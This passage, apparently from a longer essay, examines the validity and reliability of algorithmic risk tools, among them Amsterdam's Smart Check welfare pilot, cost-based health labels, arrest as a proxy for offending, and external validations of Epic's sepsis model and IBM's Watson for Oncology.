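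The pilot probably flagged too many people because the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

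The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts also conflict with each other. The Pulitzer Center article states that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. If the Lighthouse account is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers depends on figures from another period, when the applicants may have been different.

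In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. By then, the city had also abolished the Participation Council, stating in a formal decision that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

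In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (Cursor, 2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. So neither a model nor a caseworker could have met the alderman's condition of certainty in advance.

### Four kinds of consistency

If the change in Smart Check's biases was real, it was a failure of reliability. Coston and colleagues describe four kinds of reliability. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between people. Two judges who see the same score for similar defendants should usually reach similar decisions. Test-retest reliability is agreement over time. A defendant whose circumstances have not changed should get the same score on Friday as on Monday, but a different score is not a fault if the risk has changed. Inter-method reliability is agreement between instruments, such as two models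 that separately predict whether a borrower will default. Internal consistency is agreement within a single instrument. A model that gives very different scores to nearly identical people may lack it.

A reliable score can still be invalid, like the reading from a bathroom scale that always adds three kilograms. But a highly unreliable score cannot be valid, because it changes depending on who uses it or when. Evaluations also need to be repeatable. When Amsterdam re-ran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report, although the conclusions were substantively the same.

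Accuracy figures can hide a lack of inter-method reliability. Suppose two models each sort the same 1,000 people into high and low risk, and each is right about 900 of them. Each therefore makes 100 mistakes. With only two categories, the models disagree about a person whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so:

people they disagree about = 200 − 2 × mistakes they share

Two models can each make yes-or-no predictions about the same 1,000 people and be wrong about 100 of them. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree. They disagree on roughly 180 people if their mistakes are independent, and on 200 if they share none. For up to a fifth of these people, then, the result depends on which of two equally accurate models the office bought.

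Wang and colleagues cite a similar problem with models that predict whether defendants will miss a court date. The estimates for individuals are so uncertain that people with the same true risk can end up in very different risk groups. An agency can check for this by training several models and comparing their predictions. It could then give a fuller review to people whose predictions differ between models. That may not be worth the effort if a flag means a day's delay, but a defendant facing jail could fairly object that an equally good model would have recommended release.

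### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can become less reliable after an organisation starts using it. For example, the population may change, as when a recession makes previously safe borrowers default. Upstart, a company that uses models to assess loan applicants, warns that its models may not stay accurate in adverse economic conditions.

The model can also affect its own future data, as in the predictive policing loop described earlier. Wang and colleagues imagine a hiring model that assesses one group inaccurately because its data include few applicants from that group. If people in the group learn this and stop applying, the company will have even less data to correct the mistake.

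People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Defendants assessed with COMPAS answer questions such as whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to teach them a lesson, and the safer answer is easy to guess. Other responses do harm. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured the patients predicted to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, which would have weakened their incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed. But not every response to a score is a problem. A borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score probably also becomes more likely to repay the next loan.

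Coston and colleagues cite a framework by Perdomo and colleagues for the more general case, in which making a prediction influences the outcome. They call this performative prediction. Lending is a simple example, because a lender charges more interest to people it considers risky, and higher payments make default more likely. Suppose that a group of borrowers would have a 10% default rate at the ordinary interest rate, and that the extra interest adds half of whatever rate the lender predicts:

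actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The lender first predicts that 10% will default, and 15% do. It retrains the model, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. If it keeps retraining, the prediction and the outcome both approach 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated for this group, but half of the defaults happen only because of the extra interest. Someone who compared the predictions with the outcomes would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, the lender would have to offer similar borrowers different rates.

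Successful help has the opposite effect, as in the earlier child-welfare example. If flagged pupils stay in school because they got help, the model's correct flags will look like false alarms.

### Comparing the model with caseworkers

Defenders of these systems can reply that human decisions have the same faults, and Amsterdam's figures support them. Its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and stopping Smart Check meant going back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and often lacks clearly stated goals. People can also be harder to inspect than a model. Anyone with access to Smart Check could change one of its 15 inputs and see how the score changed, but nobody can test a caseworker's hunch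 that way.

There are still reasons to treat a model differently from a caseworker. A model can repeat one mistake across a whole city, whereas caseworkers make different mistakes, so someone whom one of them treats unfairly may do better with another. Staff can also reconsider what is fair as they discuss cases, while Wang and colleagues argue that a model applies one fixed definition of fairness to everyone. These arguments have some force, but a claimant also has a legitimate complaint if the decision depends on which caseworker opens the file.

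To settle the matter, a city would need to test both methods on the same applications. It could draw a random sample from all new applications and have the model and two caseworkers judge each one separately. Investigators would then examine every application in the sample without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged it. The results would show how many problems each method missed, how often it wrongly flagged people in each group, and how often the two caseworkers agreed. Repeating the test a year later would show whether either method had changed.

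If the 3% figure is right, a sample of 1,600 for such a test would contain only about 48 fraudulent applications, too few for reliable comparisons between groups. A larger sample would mean investigating more people who had done nothing wrong. Amsterdam visited every applicant at home until 2007. Smart Check was meant to reduce that sort of intrusion, so the city would probably have to start with document checks, which are less intrusive.

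If the model found more problems while wrongly flagging fewer people in every group, the city would have a strong case for using it instead of caseworkers for screening. If it found more problems but wrongly flagged more people in one group, elected officials would have to decide whether the gain was worth it. Neither result would answer de Zwart's question of whether the city should look for fraud or for people missing out on welfare.

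After the pilot, Amsterdam did plan to collect some of this evidence. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council, concedes that the city cannot prevent bias entirely because everyone has biases. It proposes random checks alongside the ones staff make on suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

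## Label studies: does the score predict the intended thing?

Random checks like the ones Amsterdam proposed would produce evidence about people whom staff had no reason to suspect. Other organisations may already hold such evidence in records that nobody used to build the model. Researchers can compare a system's existing scores with a second measure of the construct, which should be better than the label or at least have different faults.

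Let R be the score, Y the label and H the second measure. A developer who checks whether a model treats groups A and B alike usually asks whether this holds at every score:

average Y in group A at score R = average Y in group B at score R

A label study makes the same comparison on H. If the groups match on Y but not on H, the model has learned its label correctly and the problem is the label.

### Medical costs and health need

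The best-known label study is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial models to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

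Outside researchers usually see only a commercial model's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had one model's inputs, its label and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the model did not use race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995, so an audit that checked only cost predictions would have found little wrong.

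The researchers then compared the same scores with each patient's number of chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active conditions and white patients had 3.8. This count is also a proxy, because patients who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the count probably understates the gap. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

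Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score because, for the same number of conditions, their care costs $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic, and some Black patients may distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. In a hypothetical example, each condition adds $2,000 to a patient's annual costs, and Black patients cost $2,000 less than equally ill white patients. A Black patient with five conditions then costs the same as a white patient with four. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score, so more accurate cost prediction would not help.

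The paper's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Because the simulation used illnesses already in the records, it measures the size of the problem, not what a new label would achieve. To estimate the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three models on the same data, each with a different label.

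| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model worse at finding high-cost patients. That loss may matter little in practice, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and raises some other costs, such as those of primary care. So even a hospital that cared only about money would have a reason to prefer avoidable costs as the label.

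Doctors did little to correct the scores. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis using its own data on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. This confirmation is valuable because the manufacturer had a strong incentive to find a mistake. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was expected, since the new label included health and the test measured health.

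This evidence does not show that patients would get healthier under the new label, because the sickest patients may not benefit most from help. The same may be true of the pupils most likely to drop out.

### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Hospitals record illness as well as spending, but courts have no equivalent record of who commits crimes, so their risk tools rely on re-arrest. Researchers who worry about biased policing have often used arrests for violent crime instead, arguing that officers have less discretion over whether to make them.

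*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this label without using any risk score. The study used police records of nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, whom the police had recorded as Black or white. The records describe the offender whether or not the police made an arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often an offence led to an arrest.

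| Crime | Arrest rate for white offenders | Arrest rate for Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The direction of the gap is surprising, since people usually worry that arrests overstate offending by Black people. Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, the arrest rate was 54%. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each city. Tennessee's two largest cities thus closely resemble the earlier invented example of two neighbourhoods with unequal arrest rates. A risk tool trained on re-arrests across the state would tend to underestimate the risk from people like those in Memphis.

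Rape leads to an arrest much less often than assault, so a tool that predicts re-arrest for any violent crime will make sex offenders look safer than they are. The same distortion affects the inputs, because most tools use a defendant's previous arrests to measure previous crimes.

Fogliato and colleagues could not work out how wrong any particular score would be. The records do not identify offenders, so the researchers could not follow a person from one offence to the next. The records also cover only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. Some of the variation may come from how departments record incidents, since a department that leaves out those without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime.

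A developer cannot fix the label with a single correction for race. When the researchers controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the link between race and arrest varied in size and sometimes in direction with the type of crime, the place and the victim's race. Earlier research had found that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them.

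### Hospital injuries and the Allegheny tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has a similar weakness, since its label is removal from home. The hospital evidence mentioned earlier comes from *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020), which linked the records of 47,305 children reported for alleged abuse or neglect with those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh.

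Children with scores in the top 5% had hospital visits for injuries at three times the rate of those in the bottom half. The rate was about ten times as high for self-harm and for injuries that the hospital attributed to abuse. As a placebo test, the researchers looked at visits for cancer, which maltreatment should not cause, and found no link with the scores. High-scoring children were therefore not simply more likely to visit the hospital for any reason.

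This is good evidence that the score predicts more than the agency's own behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the score measures maltreatment, because the two proxies may share a flaw. Suppose that maltreatment T and poverty P vary independently, and that both affect removals and injuries:

removal = aT + bP + chance

injury = cT + dP + chance

If the chance parts are unrelated, the covariance between the two, which measures how far they move together, is:

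covariance = ac × variance of T + bd × variance of P

Even if maltreatment had no effect on removals (a = 0), the two measures would still agree if poverty increased both. The cancer test does not rule this out, because childhood cancer probably has much less to do with poverty than accidents do. A stricter placebo test would use a condition that is more common among poor children but has little to do with how their parents treat them, such as lead poisoning from old housing.

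Doctors' suspicions are another possible source of shared bias. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on a study in which injured Black children had 10% higher odds than white children of getting a diagnostic code for suspected abuse, after adjustment for income, insurance and the severity of the injury. Hospital staff also report families to the authorities, so the same suspicion can lead to both an abuse code and a removal. But a 10% difference is far too small to explain a tenfold difference, and the count of injuries from all causes hardly depends on what doctors suspect.

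The earlier concern about harm that leaves no injury is also serious. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70% of the maltreated children had no recorded injury before their diagnosis. Using more of the medical record does not solve the problem. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) concludes that models built entirely on insurance claims identify abuse and neglect with low to moderate accuracy.

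Vaithianathan had helped to design the tool. The study supports the way the score ranks children, but it does not test whether hotline workers made better decisions with it. AUT, the New Zealand university where two of the study's co-authors worked, therefore went too far when it announced that the research "confirms the value of predictive risk modelling tools". According to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county also changed the tool's target outcome in December 2018, and evidence for one label does not necessarily apply to another.

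### A test for predicting the wrong thing

The injury study checked whether the score predicted something it should. Researchers can also check whether a score predicts something unintended better than it predicts the intended outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test, using the logic of a placebo. If a model predicts race better than it predicts success at law school, there is reason to doubt that it is a model of success.

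The test works on a finished model whose scores lie between 0 and 1, and has five steps.

1. The analyst chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an impermissible proxy, which the model should not be predicting. Each must be a yes-or-no outcome.
2. The analyst calibrates the score separately for each outcome, using people set aside for this purpose. A score f becomes a probability 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)), with different values of A and B for each outcome.
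3. For every person in a separate evaluation group, the analyst calculates a loss for each outcome. One common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero.
4. The analyst ranks each person's losses, with 1 for the outcome that the score predicted best.
5. The analyst averages the rank of the impermissible proxy over everyone. With M permissible proxies and no real difference between the outcomes, the average should be (M + 2) / 2, or 2.5 if there are three. To find out how easily chance could produce a higher average, the analyst repeatedly shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes.

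If the impermissible proxy ranks worse by more than chance would explain, the result is "discriminant" and the model passes. Otherwise the result is "indiscriminant". With only one permissible proxy, the analyst compares the two losses for each person and applies a standard test to the differences.

The separate calibration matters because a score can contain information about an outcome without being a good estimate of its probability. In Coston's law-school data, half of the students had first-year grades above the median, but 93% were white. A model built to predict grades gives probabilities around 50%, which are poor estimates of the chance that a student is white even if they separate white students from others perfectly. The model passed the test for race without calibration but failed it after calibration.

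#### The law-school result

Coston trained a simple logistic model to predict above-median first-year grades from students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law-school grades and passing the bar exam.

| Outcome | Correlation with the model's predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Overall grades | 0.27 | 0.65 |
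| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The model passed for gender, which it predicted worst of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and best for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which it predicted best for 91%. Coston also tried a model designed to hide race. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, but it also failed.

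Coston treats an indiscriminant result as inconclusive because the test limits only the chance that a flawed model passes. That chance is at most 5%, but a sound model may fail if the sample is small. Suppose an analyst tests 100 sound models and 100 flawed ones, using a sample so small that only 40 of the sound ones pass. Then 60 sound models and about 95 flawed ones get an indiscriminant result, so nearly two in five of the models that fail are sound. The first remedy is therefore to collect more data. If the result persists, Coston advises reconsidering the choice of label and whether the task suits prediction at all, instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

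A small sample cannot explain the result for race, because the ranks were strongly in the wrong direction. The test also has a weakness that calibration does not remove. With a useless score, the best guess is that every student has a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. For each white student, the loss is then 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. The useless score therefore seems to predict race better than grades for 93% of students, only because most students are white.

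Coston's results suggest that this happened. In another test, the impermissible proxy was membership in the highest of five family income categories, which covered about 8% of students. The model could barely identify these students (AUROC 0.54), but after calibration its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of students. The 91% figure for race is therefore weak evidence, and the model designed to hide race may have failed for the same reason.

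The AUROC of 0.89 is much better evidence about the original model, because it does not depend on how many students are white. The model separates white from non-white students far better than it separates students with high and low grades. But part of that gap may arise because grades are a noisy measure of success. An average student at a demanding law school might have come top at another. A fairer test would measure, separately for each outcome, how much the score improves on giving every student the average probability.

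#### The criminal-justice example

Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and being Black and being under 25 as the impermissible ones. Age is a legitimate predictor of reoffending, but a court already knows a defendant's age, so the question was whether the score adds anything beyond that.

The test did not establish that the COMPAS score predicts what it is intended to predict. COMPAS had an AUROC of 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, and the p-value for age was close to 1. People under 25 were a minority of the defendants, so the base-rate problem may have contributed here too. The p-value for race was 0.0255. Because Coston was testing two proxies, the smaller p-value had to be no more than 0.025, and COMPAS missed that limit by 0.0005. If Coston had tested only race, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

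Even a pass would have meant little, because it would have shown that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and a score can do that while predicting crime badly. The test relies on the analyst's judgment that re-arrest is a permissible proxy, which the results from Memphis and Nashville make hard to accept. The data also have selective labels, since they cover only released defendants. Coston acknowledges both problems and recommends the test only alongside other checks.

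### How data scientists choose labels

All these checks came after someone had chosen a label. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had made that choice. Most had started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, rather than starting with a construct and looking for the best way to measure it. They weighed validity against how well a model could predict the target, how simple it was to explain, what it would cost, and whether it would work at other institutions.

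Validity was often the easiest criterion to compromise on. Several participants had firm cut-offs for predictive performance, such as an AUROC of 0.7, but nobody had an equivalent number for validity. One participant set out to predict heart problems in people with diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney problems. The new target was closely related to the measurements used as the model's inputs, so the model's better performance may have been partly circular. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter with a tool for patients.

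Participants also copied targets from earlier projects. Copying gives a team a precedent to cite, but it can spread a bad label through an industry. Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting costs was standard practice among companies, non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used health models by how well they predicted costs.

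The study had only 15 participants, recruited through the researchers' professional contacts, so it cannot show how common these habits are. It does show that good data scientists can catch problems that don't show up in accuracy figures. One participant had a model that accurately predicted coeliac disease test results, and wanted to use it to find undiagnosed patients in a general clinic. They then realised that doctors had ordered the tests only for people who already seemed ill. The team could not find a way around this and dropped the project.

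Another participant, who worked on an online learning platform, wanted to know whether changes to the lessons helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from pupils' performance in an early lesson, then checked the estimates against the test scores it had. A hospital or benefits office could similarly train a model on the label it has for everyone, pay for careful assessments of a few hundred randomly chosen people, and compare the model's scores with those assessments.

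## External validation: does accuracy hold in a new place?

A model with a well-chosen label can still fail when an organisation uses it somewhere new. The patients may be older, the staff may record symptoms differently, or the laboratory may take longer to return results. Developers usually test a model on cases they set aside from the organisations that supplied the training data. In an external validation, researchers test it on people from somewhere else. They keep the model unchanged, calculate everyone's scores, apply the cut-off that staff use in practice, and compare the flags with what happened to each person. If they retrain the model on local data first, they learn whether the method works there, but not whether the original model does.

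### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model from 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model in 2021 at their hospital, Michigan Medicine, which was not part of the three systems. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises the results. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, the AUROC was only 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

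About 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model flagged 181, of which 22 involved sepsis, so roughly one flag in eight was correct. It missed the other 44 sepsis cases. Doctors had given prompt antibiotics to most of the 22 patients it correctly flagged. The model flagged only about five patients per 1,000 hospitalisations who had sepsis and had not received timely treatment. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each such patient.

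Jercich quotes Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients (the same five in every 1,000) whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

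The complaint about the cut-off is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hospital committee had chosen 6 for its real alerts and that Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases than the 67% already missed at 6. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every possible cut-off.

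### What counts as sepsis

A more serious disagreement was about how to define sepsis and date its onset. Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan researchers instead used clinical criteria close to those of two federal health agencies, and counted only scores generated before a patient met those criteria. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

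Later results suggest that the definition accounts for some of the gap. Another evaluation of the first model, which also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, but the hospitals were different too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies totaling 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied so much between sites that chance could explain almost none of the variation, so this average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

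A model's measured accuracy can change with the definition of sepsis, even when the patients are the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. Three established definitions of sepsis gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A vendor could honestly quote any of these AUROCs, so a buyer needs to ask which definition the vendor used.

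### Reading the doctors' orders

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order goes into the patient's record, the model uses it as an input, and the patient's risk score rises. An hour later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares those two times will credit the model with an hour's warning, although the doctor had already acted.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered for the first Epic model, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

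| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the patient met the definition or clinicians placed any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing when judged only on its scores from before clinicians acted. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. A program that flagged every patient with such an order would have caught more than twice as many cases in advance as the model did, without giving staff any new information.

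However, the model probably relied on orders less than the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 suggests. Predicting sepsis is harder earlier in a stay, when the record contains less data. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the lack of early data affected both models equally, it would explain about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop. Epic responded that organisations using the model in other workflows had found benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

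*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that external validation will not necessarily expose this shortcut. Doctors in most hospitals order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on those orders may score well in one hospital after another. Such information can be very predictive. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published results of models with full health records.

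A model that uses doctors' orders could still help a busy ward decide which patients with suspected sepsis to see first. But a hospital that buys a model to catch cases its doctors overlook needs to test it on scores from before those doctors acted. Otherwise the model may fail in the hospitals that need it most, where staff are slow to suspect sepsis and so place few early orders.

### The revised model

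Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The most extensive test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model beforehand. To compare the systems, the researchers chose the cut-off in each that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

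| Health system | Cut-off needed | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning for correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version is clearly better than the first. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its flags were correct. The new version still did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers included only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests.

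The cut-offs varied widely, so a hospital cannot safely copy one from elsewhere. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The model was most accurate where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in patients who develop it later in a hospital stay, whose illnesses are often more complex.

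These figures leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition also required clinicians to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis clinicians never suspected did not count as cases. The test therefore cannot measure how well the model finds the patients who would benefit most from an alert.

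Live alerts may also have influenced the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that lead to a patient being recorded as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running their version without showing clinicians the scores.

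Researchers testing a sepsis model concluded that its accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. That seems too generous, because in one of their analyses, which used the sepsis definition the model was trained on, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. A change in the mix of patients may explain part of this drop, since another measure of accuracy improved.

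### A model that transferred

All these health systems had tuned or trained the second version on their own data, so none of the results shows whether one fixed model works in a new place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running Epic's standard version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Clinicians did not see the scores.

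The model transferred well by the usual measure, AUROC. It scored 0.86, within the range of 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported for the three health systems that supplied the training data. At a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model flagged 62% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, compared with the 14% to 20% Epic had reported at a similar sensitivity. About 33 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and the model flagged 20 of these while raising about 120 false alarms.

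The usual measure is based on whether each patient's highest score crossed the cut-off before sepsis began. But a nurse looking at a score wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also took each patient's highest recent score every hour and checked whether sepsis began in the following eight hours. By this measure, the AUROC was only 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

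One reason for the difference is that patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with it. The scores of patients without sepsis had less time to rise, which makes the model look better at separating the two groups. But the hourly measure may understate the model's accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues averaged the results for each hour after admission, which may have given little weight to the model's ability to recognise that sepsis is much more likely at the start of a stay. Two studies that also assessed individual scores but did not average them by hour, by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four to twelve hours.

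Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. The silence after a false alarm can suppress a correct alert a few hours later. A hospital should therefore test both the model and the full alert system it plans to run, including any silencing.

### Watson for Oncology

Researchers can check a sepsis score against what happens to the patient, but a treatment recommendation is harder to check because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment. Hospitals therefore compared the cancer treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended with those recommended by a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to discuss difficult cases. IBM's *At ASCO 2017 Clinicians Present New Evidence about Watson Cognitive Technology* (2017) reported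 agreement in "up to 96% of cases", a figure from 112 lung cancer cases at the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore, India.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that a later study of colon cancer in South Korea found agreement of only 48.9%. This figure and the earlier 96% measure different things, so they don't show that Watson's accuracy halved. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The Korean figure counts only the first category as agreement, and it rises to 65.8% if the second counts too. The 96% is also not Manipal's figure for colon cancer, which was 81%. If that 81% includes treatments "for consideration", the gap between the two hospitals' results shrinks from 47 percentage points to 15. Manipal's breast cancer figure did include them, according to ecancer's *IBM Watson for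 Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendations*.

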